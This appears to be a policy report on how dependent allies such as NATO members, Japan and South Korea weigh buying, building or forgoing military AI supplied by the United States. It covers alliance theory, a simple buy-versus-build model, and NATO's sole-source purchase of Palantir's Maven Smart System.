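# How allied states adopt or restrain military AI supplied by a dominant power

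## Allies, security patrons and the military AI they trade

A dependent ally is a state that relies on a stronger state, its patron, for both its security and important military systems. Most European members of NATO depend on the United States in this way, as do Japan, South Korea and Australia. For decades, these systems were mainly aircraft, missiles and radars. Now they include weapons that select their own targets, software that helps a headquarters decide what to strike, and the large AI models that American companies sell to civilian and military customers.

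Each ally has to decide whether to buy military AI, whether to deploy it, and what its forces may do with it. The seller is often a private company, but the patron's government usually has a say through export controls, which require official permission before a technology or service reaches foreigners. The ally therefore bargains over software with the country it expects to help it in a war.

### Promising to fight for another country

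Deterrence means using a threat to dissuade someone from an act. A state practises homeland deterrence when it threatens to retaliate for an attack on itself, and extended deterrence when it makes the same threat on behalf of an ally. Luebkemeier (2025), writing for the German research institute SWP, illustrates the difference by comparing Hawaii with NATO's European members, which also lie an ocean away from the American mainland. Washington does not have to pledge formally to defend Hawaii, because an attack there is plainly an attack on America, but Europe does need a pledge. Most writers call this pledge a guarantee. Luebkemeier calls it a commitment, because whether and how a president honours it will depend on American interests at the time, including national survival. Thomas Schelling made the same distinction in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.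 He wrote that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France.

Allies can reasonably doubt a patron's promise to defend them against a nuclear-armed attacker, because keeping it would put the patron's own cities at risk. President Charles de Gaulle of France raised this objection with John F. Kennedy in 1961, and people still ask whether an American president would trade New York for Paris. The objection applies to any patron, not only the United States. In *A hole in the nuclear umbrella?*, Desmaele and Cooper (2026) apply it to current proposals for a French or British nuclear umbrella over Europe, asking why trading Paris or London for Tallinn would be any more plausible.

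A bigger arsenal does not solve this problem. Luebkemeier cites Henry Kissinger's rule that deterrence is the product, not the sum, of military strength, the will to use it, and the adversary's belief in both, so if any of these is zero, there is no deterrence. Schelling's remedy was for the patron to give up its own ways out, so that it could no longer back down without serious loss. Stationing troops on the ally's territory partly achieves this. A small force of this kind, called a tripwire, could not stop an invasion, but if it were lost, the patron would be fighting for its own people as well as to keep its promise.

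Assurance is the effort to convince an ally that its patron will keep its promise. It may be harder than deterring an adversary. Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister from 1964 to 1970, quipped that five per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but the Europeans needed ninety-five per cent to feel reassured. Even a small chance of nuclear war may deter an adversary, but an ally that would lose its country if the promise failed needs much more certainty.

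A more credible security guarantee can also alarm an ally. In *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, Sukin surveyed 1,233 people in Britain in April and May 2021 about a hypothetical Russian attack on a NATO state, varying the credibility of the American guarantee. Sukin found little sign that a more credible guarantee lowered support for spending on British forces, as it should if guarantees substitute for national forces. Credible guarantees instead raised fears that the United States would drag Britain into a war, and those fears were associated with support for investing in British nuclear weapons. The result may not extend to government decisions, since the respondents were an online sample of the public, or to most other allies, which have no nuclear arsenal to invest in. Still, it is evidence against the view that a patron can calm its allies simply by sounding more determined.

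### The alliance dilemma

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984) built a theory on the tension between two fears, abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment is an ally's failure to help when a state needs it. Entrapment happens when an ally draws a state into a conflict that the state did not choose. Snyder credited both terms to an earlier book by Michael Mandelbaum.

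*High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) explains that moving closer to an ally lowers a state's risk of abandonment but raises its risk of entrapment, and that moving away does the reverse. An ally that is backed in everything has no reason to leave, but it grows bolder because it can count on support, and it may start a conflict. If the state keeps its distance, it stays out of its ally's quarrels, but the ally begins to doubt it and may look for a better partner.

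South Korea tried to manage both risks at once during the North Korean nuclear crisis of 2002 to 2005. Washington kept a military strike among its options, and officials in Seoul had estimates of massive civilian casualties. President Roh Moo-hyun's government pressed for negotiations and took only a partial role in an American-led scheme to stop weapons shipments. In 2004 it also sent troops to Iraq, despite a backlash at home. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) argues that this show of loyalty gave Washington a reason to soften its position in the talks with North Korea.

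Snyder thought the dilemma was fairly weak in Cold War NATO. The European powers before 1914 could realign, so each had to worry about losing its partners. During the Cold War, security interests tied West European states to the United States whatever their sympathies. Peh and colleagues see the same lack of alternatives more pessimistically. They conclude that the weaker ally can neither prevent its patron's wars nor do without its protection, and that it fears both outcomes more than the patron does.

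The two risks do not always trade off, because a patron's conduct can raise both. *Alliance Dilemmas Under the Trump Administration* (Ko, 2026) describes South Korea's position in early 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran restricted tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for around 70 per cent of South Korea's oil imports. Washington called on Seoul and other allies to get involved, and in late March President Trump said that the United States would "remember" the countries that had sent no warships. The United States also reportedly moved military assets, including the THAAD missile-defence system, from South Korea to the Middle East while North Korea continued to test missiles. Seoul faced both a weaker defence at home and a demand to join a distant war. Ko is a severe critic of Trump and reads motives into these events that others might not, but South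 Korea faced both risks whatever the motives were.

It is less clear how often entrapment leads to war. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research on the risk to the United States. It found that scholars had identified no war that an emboldened ally had pulled the country into, although concern for its reputation, or a habit of taking on allies' interests as its own, contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. This offers limited reassurance to a dependent ally, because the United States can restrain a client by withholding military and economic aid, while the client has no comparable leverage over the United States.

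### Treaty allies and partners

A defence treaty reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. But it requires each member to help the victim only by taking "such action as it deems necessary", in the wording Rubin quotes, which may include armed force.

Taiwan and Ukraine have no defence treaty with the United States, so this report counts them as partners. The Taiwan Relations Act, the American law on dealings with the island, leaves open whether the United States would fight for it. President Biden said four times that it would, but White House officials maintained that policy had not changed. Ukraine has received American weapons and intelligence.

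Snyder used "abandonment" for the breach of a specific alliance obligation. In that strict sense, a patron cannot abandon a state to which it never promised anything, but it can stop supplying that state. The patron's help to a partner at war consists of weapons, data and satellite links, so losing them is close to what abandonment means for a treaty ally. A NATO member that loses access to an American program still has the treaty, though its government may well start to question whether it can rely on the treaty.

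### What the buyer receives

Military AI products differ a good deal in how much of them ever leaves the supplier's hands.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters, is an old example. Many uncrewed aircraft and boats are not autonomous, because a person steers them or approves each shot, though new software may change that. The buyer physically possesses the weapon and can store it, take it apart, and in principle fire it during a quarrel with the seller. But spare parts, software updates and the data the weapon uses to recognise enemy equipment commonly come from the manufacturer, and a drone without them becomes less useful each year.

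A decision-support system combines data and recommends actions, including targets, while people keep the formal decision. NATO bought one such system, the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir in 2025. The buyer typically receives a licence to run the software, usually for a fixed term, with updates and engineers from the supplier. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can close the account, whereas a copy on the buyer's own servers can keep working after the supplier stops helping, until the licence expires or the data go stale.

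A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Customers usually send text or images to a data centre run by the developer or a cloud company, and get answers back. When the service ends, they have no copy of the model. Some developers, however, publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which lets a buyer with enough computers keep a working copy. A developer may also install a model on a government's closed network, which gives the government more control over the hardware but not ownership of the model.

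Cloud computing, satellite communications and commercial satellite imagery are also continuing services, and weapons and targeting software depend on them. A long-range drone may need a satellite link to its pilot, and a targeting program is little use without recent images. An army that owns a drone outright can therefore lose most of the drone's value when a provider ends a subscription, and the cutoffs of 2026 showed that this risk is real.

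### Acquiring, deploying and limiting

"Adopting" military AI covers three separate decisions. A government decides to acquire a system when it signs a contract or accepts a gift, to deploy it when it hands it to units that may have to fight with it, and to limit its use when it rules out certain targets, places or functions, or requires a person's approval before a strike. Often a procurement agency makes the first decision, the armed forces the second, and lawyers or a parliament the third, sometimes years apart.

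Acquiring a military system, fielding it and using its autonomous functions are separate decisions. An army may buy armed drones and leave them in a depot. It may field a weapon with an autonomous mode but forbid its crews to switch that mode on. A country can also host a system it has not acquired, as South Korea did with the American THAAD launchers, in which case the owner decides when to remove it.

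A government may even try to limit the use of forces that it neither bought nor commands. Roh insisted that American troops in Korea should stay out of disputes in Northeast Asia unless Seoul consented. Peh and colleagues recount that in 2017, when Trump was threatening North Korea, President Moon Jae-in declared that no military action would take place on the peninsula without Seoul's consent or at least prior consultation. Such declarations hold only as far as the patron accepts them. Luebkemeier observes that a patron insists on making the final decision about using nuclear weapons; it may consult the ally, but the ally has no right to veto or demand their use.

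A purchase is poor evidence of use. Governments tend to announce contracts but keep the rules of engagement secret, so the public record shows far more about what allies buy than about what they let the systems do.

### Restraint and hedging

Restraint is a decision not to acquire a system, or to limit how forces deploy or use it, for legal, moral, political or strategic reasons. Hedging means keeping the patron's protection and products while building alternatives in case either fails. Both can begin with a government turning down a foreign product. A government that rejects an American targeting system because it objects to software proposing whom to kill should not want a domestic one either, but a government that worries Washington could switch the system off may order a similar one from a company at home. What the government funds afterwards is better evidence of its motive than the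 refusal alone.

Britain was an early example of an ally that wanted its own version of a weapon its patron already had. It built a thermonuclear weapon in the 1950s while staying in the alliance and under American protection. According to the historian John Baylis, whom Sukin cites, it did so partly to gain influence over a US government that British ministers thought rash. Recent proposals are more modest, and they do not require leaving the alliance either. Desmaele and Cooper want European states to invest in long-range conventional missiles that would strengthen their defence with or without American help. Ko reports that South Korean President Lee Jae-myung responded to the events of 2026 by calling for stronger national defences and the timely transfer of wartime command over Korean forces from the United States.

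A government can combine the two. For example, it could pay for a national targeting system to avoid depending on an American one, and still require an officer to approve every strike.

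## How a dependent ally weighs buying against building or abstaining

A government that wants a military AI system can buy it from its patron, build one at home, or do without. Political scientists have long studied an older form of this choice, between arming and finding an ally. Their work explains well what a patron wants in return for its help and when it will supply weapons, but offers less guidance on how the weaker state should choose.

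### What the weaker side gives up

James Morrow's *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) defines a state's security as its ability to preserve the arrangements it already likes, and its autonomy as its freedom to pursue the changes it wants. In an asymmetric alliance, the minor power gains security through the major power's protection. In return, the major power gains autonomy through military bases or a say in the minor power's foreign and domestic policy.

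Morrow expected alliances between a major and a minor power to outlast alliances between equals, and he tested his theory on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. Equal allies have to renegotiate who gets what when one of them grows stronger, but little changes when a minor power does, because its patron never valued it mainly for its army. The minor power still provides bases and relies on the patron for most of its protection.

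Japan's 1960 treaty with the United States looks like this bargain because it exchanged bases for protection, but Miyaoka points out in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* that Japan has also contributed more and more to American security. Its military spending has risen since the 1960s, except in the 2000s. Agreements with Washington widened the two countries' cooperation from the defence of Japan in 1978 to conflicts nearby in 1997 and attacks on other countries in 2015. Japan regained little autonomy in return. The area of the American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. Miyaoka suggests several reasons, including that Tokyo itself wants the troops there as a tripwire. Japan is a single case, but it gives an ally little reason to assume that Washington will ask for less elsewhere if the ally buys more American equipment.

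Morrow (1993), in *Arms versus allies*, compared the domestic opposition that arming and allying can each provoke. Arms take money from other uses, while an alliance requires a government to give up interests that conflict with its ally's. His main case was Austria and France in the 1860s. Standard theories predict that they would ally, because Prussia threatened both. Morrow argued that they armed separately because it was politically easier at home. Arming separately protected neither state from Prussia, which defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71.

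Morrow's 1993 article covers only alliances between major powers. A dependent ally usually has its alliance already and is deciding where to get its weapons. Buying from the patron costs money, as arms do, and can also require the ally to compromise its interests, as an alliance does, because the seller may attach conditions. Building at home lets the patron impose fewer conditions, but the ally may pay more or get a worse system. *With or without you* (2025) describes the same tension among secondary states generally, which will give up some autonomy for a great power's protection but still want to limit their dependence on it.

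### When a patron supplies arms

An ally can buy only what its patron agrees to sell. In *To Arm or to Ally?*, Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016) describe a "patron's dilemma" in which the patron wants to keep a weaker state safe without being dragged into that state's wars. They argue that the patron first decides whether to offer a treaty, based on how far the weaker state's main enemy also threatens the patron's own core interests. The patron then sends arms if the weaker state could not deter or defeat that enemy with the forces it has. If the weaker state could, more arms might only tempt it to start a fight.

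| | The weaker state is outmatched | The weaker state can cope |
|---|---|---|
| **The threat is closely shared** | Treaty and costly arms (Taiwan, 1954–72) | Treaty without costly arms |
| **The threat is partly shared** | Costly arms without an unconditional treaty (Taiwan from 1979, Israel 1969–73) | Neither (Israel, 1961–68) |

"Costly" arms meet at least two of three conditions: the patron sends a lot of them, they include offensive weapons, or a lasting arrangement promises more. A patron that supplies arms on these terms shows that it cares about the recipient, but it has not promised to fight. This helps explain why American treaty allies received only 2 per cent of US foreign military financing in 2015, while five states without a treaty received over 90 per cent. (The figure leaves out weapons that richer allies paid for themselves.)

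Taiwan depended on a patron whose view of the threat changed. In 1954 the United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan and armed it against communist China, but it also worried that Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, would try to retake the mainland and pull the United States into the war. It therefore supplied fighters and small warships but refused the bombers and landing craft that an invasion would need. In the early 1970s Washington began courting Beijing as a counterweight to Moscow. It recognised the Beijing government in 1979, and the treaty with Taiwan ended soon afterwards. Arms sales continued, but Washington offered the short-range F-5 and turned down requests for the more capable F-4 and F-16.

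In Israel's case, the military balance changed. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion asked President Kennedy in 1963 for a security pact, or else for arms equal to those of Israel's Arab neighbours. Kennedy thought Israel was already strong enough and wanted good relations with Egypt, so he refused the pact and supplied only defensive anti-aircraft missiles. After the 1967 war, the Soviet Union sent large numbers of weapons and advisers to Egypt, and American officials grew less sure that Israel could defend itself. In 1968 President Johnson agreed to sell Israel F-4 Phantoms. In exchange, Israel repeated its pledge not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and promised not to use American aircraft to carry them.

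The theory fits both cases well, though they are only two. McKoy (2017), in *Article Review 72*, doubts that "shared threat" is as separate from domestic politics as it looks. Washington knew of the split between Moscow and Beijing years before Nixon approached China. In 1964 it even sounded out the Soviets about a joint attack on China to prevent its first nuclear test. McKoy thinks that opposition at home to the Vietnam War did much to change how American leaders saw China. He adds that officials may not record such motives, or even notice them, so archives can make a decision look more strategic than it was. If McKoy is right, an ally cannot predict its supply from geopolitics alone, because an election in the patron's country can change who counts as a shared enemy.

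Both cases also suggest that a patron will hold back systems that would let the weaker state start or widen a war by itself. American officials thought they could distinguish offensive equipment, such as landing craft, from defensive missiles. Targeting software is harder to classify because the same program can find an invading column or a headquarters deep inside a neighbour's territory. A patron worried about entrapment may therefore prefer to sell the program but control the data it uses.

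### Arming an ally that fears being left

Arms can also keep an ally that fears abandonment from starting a war. Bradley Smith (2020), in *Arms Transfers and the Dynamics of Intervention*, considers a weaker state whose patron would fight for it today but may not in a few years. If that state expects to face its enemy alone later, it has a reason to entrap its patron deliberately by attacking now, while the patron would still join in.

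Weapons reduce a state's temptation to act before it loses its patron, because a well-armed state has less to fear from that loss. In Smith's formal model, a patron whose commitment is stable does not need to send arms, but sending them can keep the peace when its commitment is likely to weaken.

This result is about how rational governments would behave, and real ones may have other options, such as the negotiations with North Korea that Seoul pressed for in the crises Peh and colleagues studied.

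Smith's argument also depends on the weapons still working after the patron loses interest in the ally. A missile in a warehouse would still work for at least some years, but a targeting service that runs on the patron's servers may not, because the patron could withdraw it along with its protection. An ally that expects this would fear the future as much as if it had received nothing. Smith's argument therefore implies that a patron that wants to calm a nervous ally should supply systems the patron cannot easily switch off, even though it would give up influence over how the ally uses them.

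### A simple model

Yarhi-Milo and colleagues assume that the weaker state wants as much commitment as it can get, and they concentrate on the patron's decision. A small model can show the decision from the buyer's side. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities, all except w measured on the same scale of military value:

- A is the value of the patron's system when it works.
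- B is the value of a domestic system.
- w is the chance that the patron's system is withheld when the ally needs it.
- L is the cost of the concessions the patron demands for supplying it.
- G is the effect of the purchase on the patron's willingness to help in a war. It can be negative.

If the two systems cost the same, the ally should buy when

(1 − w)A + G − L > B.

Suppose the patron's system is worth 1, the domestic one is worth 0.8, and G and L are both zero. Buying is then better if w, the chance of losing the patron's system, is below 0.2. If buying required concessions worth 0.1, that limit would fall to 0.1. If buying instead brought extra help worth 0.1 from the patron, the limit would rise to 0.3.

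The B in the formula has to be the value of everything the ally could run without its patron, and governments can easily overestimate it by including capabilities that depend on the patron. IISS's *A European Way of War Without the United States* (2026) observes that NATO's European members match or exceed Russia in several categories of equipment. But the United States provides a disproportionate share of the functions that turn separate tanks, ships and aircraft into a coordinated force. A European targeting program that still needed American satellite data might be as good as an American one in a demonstration and much worse in a war.

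L can be large, as Israel's nuclear promises show. Israel was not unusual in facing such demands: *Arms as Influence* (1994) collected 191 attempts by the United States to influence other states through arms between 1950 and 1992. But the weaker side does not always concede what the patron asks. Kim (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, describes "demand evasion", in which an ally avoids answering a repeated request without provoking punishment. *Arms for influence?* argues that junior partners often constrain the major power and extract more resources from it. An ally that is good at this should use a lower L than the patron's list of demands suggests.

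A partner without a treaty may have to adjust its policy towards other countries to obtain arms. *Fighting to Be Friends* shows formally that a state can reassure a doubtful patron by how it bargains with third parties before an alliance exists. A concession to one of the patron's friends would therefore belong in L, even if it isn't in the arms contract.

In theory, G could be positive or negative. A long-term supply arrangement ties the patron's reputation to the buyer's success, and Yarhi-Milo and colleagues argue that the patron then suffers if the buyer loses. That would make G positive. But a patron could also treat arms as a substitute for sending its own forces, as the buyer does in Smith's model. If the patron feels it has done enough by selling the software, G is negative.

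### Why the average chance of a cutoff misleads

Estimating w from how often the patron has withheld a system in the past may give too low a figure. For most treaty allies the past rate is close to zero, but most of that record comes from peacetime or from wars that the patron supported. A patron has little reason to disable a system that is helping it win, and much more reason when it opposes the ally's war or wants the ally to accept a settlement.

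Kinsella (1998), in *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, raised the same concern about conventional weapons. He hypothesised that a state dependent on imported arms restrains its foreign policy because its shipments may be curtailed in a regional crisis. The scarcity of recorded cutoffs may therefore partly reflect allies that avoided quarrels for fear of losing supplies. In the model's terms, these allies would have kept w low by accepting a higher L.

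Suppose w is 0.02 in a war where the ally and the patron have the same interests, and 0.5 in a war where their interests diverge. The best choice now depends on which kind of war the ally expects. In the table, A is still 1, B is still 0.8, and G and L are still zero.

| Odds of shared and diverging interests | Average w | Value of buying | Value of building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
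| 80/20 | 0.116 | 0.884 | 0.8 | Buy |
| 50/50 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.8 | Build |

The systems and the patron's behaviour in each kind of war are the same in both rows, which differ only in the ally's expectations. The choice switches when the chance of diverging interests reaches 37.5 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree on every technical fact about an American system and still make opposite decisions if one expects to fight Russia alongside Washington and the other expects to fight while Washington presses for a deal.

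Even a correct average chance of a cutoff can lead to the wrong choice, because it treats a working system as equally valuable in both wars. In a war of shared interests, the patron's own forces may be there, and the ally can manage with a weaker system. In a war of diverging interests, it may be alone. Suppose the odds are still 80/20, but a working system is worth three times as much in the war of diverging interests. Buying is then worth 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 3, or 1.084, and building is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 3, or 1.12. Building is now slightly better, although the average chance of a cutoff is still only 0.116.

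A defence ministry needs to ask how reliable a supplier would be in the war where the ministry most needs the system, rather than how reliable the supplier is in general.

### Buying a backup

An ally with enough money can buy the patron's system and keep a domestic one as a backup. The backup is useful only when the patron's system is unavailable, so it adds wB and is worth having if wB exceeds its cost.

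At 80/20 odds, with the original equal stakes, this gain is 0.116 × 0.8, or about 0.09. At 50/50 it is 0.208. An ally that is fairly sure of its patron should pay only for a cheap backup, perhaps a simpler program that covers the most urgent tasks. One that expects disagreements can justify spending more than twice as much. At 50/50, the two systems together are worth 0.948 before the cost of the second one, compared with 0.8 for the domestic system alone. Even an ally with good reason to build may therefore want to buy as well, if the patron's price is low enough.

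The formula holds only if the backup works when the main system fails. The backup needs trained crews and current data, and it can't share an American cloud provider or satellite network with the main system. If one order from Washington could stop both, the ally has paid for two systems and is no safer than it would be with one.

A backup might also lower both w and L, because a patron gains less by threatening to cut off an ally that can carry on without it. The patron therefore has a reason to discourage the backup. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues note that advanced arms can spread technology to the recipient, which makes it less dependent and reduces the patron's leverage.

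### Doing without

To include abstention, the model must account for prices and for the harm a system might do, such as striking civilians by mistake or speeding up a crisis. Suppose this harm is H, each system costs 0.3, and having no system is worth zero. At 80/20 odds, buying is worth 0.584 − H and building is worth 0.5 − H, so the ally should abstain if H is more than 0.584.

If a domestic system would do the same harm as an imported one, H affects only whether an ally acquires such a system at all, not which one it chooses. Fear of a cutoff does affect that choice, because it lowers the value of the patron's system but not that of the domestic one. An ally can also buy a system and restrict its use, which reduces H but gives up some of A.

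Many small states cannot build a targeting system or a frontier model at any realistic price, so they can only buy or abstain. If H is zero and the price is 0.3, buying is better than abstaining as long as w is below 0.7. A small state may sensibly keep using a supplier it does not trust, because an unreliable system can still be much better than none. But this holds only if a cutoff leaves the state no worse off than before it bought the system. An army that has disbanded its map-readers and forgotten its old radio procedures could lose more in a cutoff than it gained from the software.

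### What the model leaves out

The model compares two finished systems, but in practice the patron's is often available now and the domestic one is years away. If there is a one-in-four chance of war before the domestic system is ready, that system's expected value falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the ally should accept a cutoff risk of up to 0.4. A country that expects an attack soon will therefore buy on terms that a safer country would refuse.

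The chance to learn is a reason to build. A country's first targeting program may be poor, but the engineers who made it can make a better second one, and a country that only buys may never acquire those engineers. Buying also builds knowledge, mostly among the officers who use the system. A single value for B leaves out this learning because it describes one moment. The patron's product also keeps improving, so a domestic system that does not improve will fall further behind.

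The adversary may also react. Benson and Smith (2021) argue in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* that enemies rarely attack to stop an alliance that will shift the balance of power against them because the prospective allies can offer concessions to offset the enemy's expected loss. Such bargains, they argue, require limits on the alliance's power or on how fast it takes effect. A large purchase of military AI might alarm an adversary in a similar way. If so, an ally could have reason to introduce the system gradually or leave out its most threatening functions, even when the formula implies that more is better.

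Finally, H treats moral objections as something that enough military value can outweigh. Some governments see them that way, but a government that believes a machine must never decide to kill a person would not change its decision however much A improved or w fell.

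## Why NATO bought American command software

NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System in March 2025 to help its headquarters follow a war and choose targets. It chose the American product without holding a competition, although Europe has defence software firms of its own. Several of the officers involved have publicly explained the choice.

### From sensor data to a recommended target

The software grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Most public information about how the system works concerns the American version. The fullest account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

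The software first puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. Before Maven, analysts had to consult several systems and sometimes compared printouts from different terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that people then spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

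Next, image-recognition models search the pictures and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst checks the label. A user can then select the target, and the software proposes weapons or aircraft that could strike it, comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The strike request goes to the chain of command for approval, as Probasco explains in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). After the strike, staff can watch the result on the same screen and save their damage assessment.

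Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. They let staff ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns in thousands of detections, and develop possible courses of action. According to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, these models raised the American system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 (cited in GZERO Media, 2026).

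NATO's version can run models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It tracks Russian forces along NATO's eastern border. The system would raise an alarm if Russia moved elite airborne troops towards the Baltic states, according to a *Times* report that the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал summarised in *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*.

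An analyst confirms what an image shows, a user picks a target and a weapon, and a commander approves the strike. The value of these human checks depends on how much time each person has and whether the data are right. During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces accidentally struck a girls' school. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had been part of the military base next door until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Defense One (2026) concluded that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. The school strike alone does not prove this, since an old record could have misled a slower staff too, though they would have had more time to notice the mistake. Manson also thinks the ability to cross-check targets is eroding.

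Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, says in Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed* that the AI does not make the decision and only shortens the time a person needs to make a good one. His head of AI, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, expects less human involvement in future. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, he describes machines passing data directly to each other, with people stepping in only when they must. NATO's doctrine does not yet reflect either view. In *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, JAPCC, a military air-power centre, lists the relationship between people and AI in tactical targeting among the major issues that NATO still has to address.

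### A six-month purchase

NATO's technology agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined what it needed. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) calls this one of the fastest procurements in the alliance's history. It was fast partly because NATO considered no rival bids. A representative of SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium, confirmed the sole-source purchase to Rozouvan (*NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*).

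Bringing the system fully into service took another fifteen months. Staff first used it in an exercise in May 2025, but the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) reports that David called a larger exercise later that year its first real test. By March 2026, SHAPE and the command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had the software, and the command at Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive it in April or May. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, told Rozouvan that NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (*NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

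On 22 June 2026 the system reached full technical operational capability, meaning it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network. It had yet to be rolled out across all the subordinate headquarters. The milestone shows that the software does what NATO ordered, but is weaker evidence that the staffs have learned to use it well.

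NATO and Palantir have not disclosed the price. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) cites a Euronews figure of €480 million. That figure may come from a different contract. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports that in 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir $480 million over five years for the Army's own Maven system. Without a price or a rival bid, outsiders cannot tell how much extra NATO paid to get the system quickly.

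### The buyers' reasons

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, told Politico that the alliance wanted an off-the-shelf system the United States already used, because this was the quickest way to meet an urgent need. He saw "no real competitor" to Palantir that could deliver something similar fast enough, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. He blamed the lack of a competitor partly on decades of European underinvestment in cloud computing and semiconductors.

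Vandier claims that Europe could not deliver a comparable system in time, which leaves open whether it could build one eventually. NATO set the deadline itself, and a short deadline favours a company with a finished product. NATO had some reason to hurry, since its officials have warned that Russia might be able to mount a large attack on allied territory as early as 2029. But the fifteen months between purchase and full capability suggest that NATO might have had time for a brief competition, although its staffs would then have started training later.

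General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO's operations, gave performance as the reason for buying Palantir's software. He told Reuters, in an interview published by CNA, that he had yet to find anything else that combined such diverse data and helped people make sense of it so flexibly. Some European officials agree that Europe has no exact equivalent with Palantir's scale and operational experience.

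The best-known measure of Maven's performance comes from American exercises in which, Probasco reports, a targeting team of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. This is good evidence that the software saves a great deal of labour, but because the comparison was with methods from about twenty years earlier, it does not show that Palantir's product is better than another company's.

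NATO also gains from using the same system as American forces. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* points out that members have struggled for decades with incompatible equipment, including fuel nozzles that do not fit foreign tanks. American commands around the world, including European Command in Stuttgart, already relied on Maven, and SHAPE's representative told Rozouvan that nine NATO countries had also used it. The American version includes a tool that helps staff apply the rules on releasing intelligence to foreigners and sends approved material to partners, which could get American intelligence to allies sooner.

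A cutoff is also a smaller risk for NATO's headquarters than for a national army. The alliance acts by consensus and an American general commands its operations, so it is unlikely to fight a war that Washington opposes, whereas a national army might have to. Palantir says that neither it nor the US government can switch the software off, but even a government that doubted this could reasonably accept the risk for a NATO headquarters and refuse it for its own forces.

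### Britain's renewed agreement

Palantir supplies Britain's own forces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023) records a £75 million deal from December 2022 to November 2025. Its successor, recorded in the ministry's *UK5* (2025), is worth £240.6 million from April 2026 to March 2029. Average spending rises from £25 million a year to about £80 million, though the later agreement may cover more software and support.

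The ministry again chose Palantir without a competition. Defence Minister Luke Pollard gave Parliament two legal grounds, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*: there was no reasonable alternative, and a new supplier's product would be incompatible with the existing one. According to the ministry's notice, only Palantir can license the architecture used for the ministry's data analysis, and leaving would mean rebuilding that architecture, getting new security approvals and retraining staff. The notice adds that leaving would disrupt operations and reduce interoperability with NATO and other allies.

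These costs are real, but most of them follow from the earlier decision to use Palantir. They explain why Britain stayed, but are much weaker evidence about whether Palantir was the best choice to begin with. A government comparing a foreign system with a domestic one should therefore include the cost of leaving later, which grows as staff learn the software and build on it. NATO's own cost of leaving is already growing. David said on social media that NATO staff built and deployed more than 50 applications within Maven during 2025, Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

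Each purchase also strengthens the case for the next one. NATO pointed to the member countries where Maven was already active, and Britain then cited compatibility with NATO's and other allies' Palantir systems. A government that would have preferred another supplier may choose Palantir because its allies did.

### Allies with and without AI

A shared purchase appeals to countries that could not build such software themselves. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) predicted that alliances would divide into members with military AI and members without it. Developing AI takes money, skilled people and a defence bureaucracy that can absorb new technology, and many of NATO's poorer members were still replacing Cold War equipment. If fighting comes to require AI, members without it will contribute less and the others will have to do more, which is likely to cause resentment.

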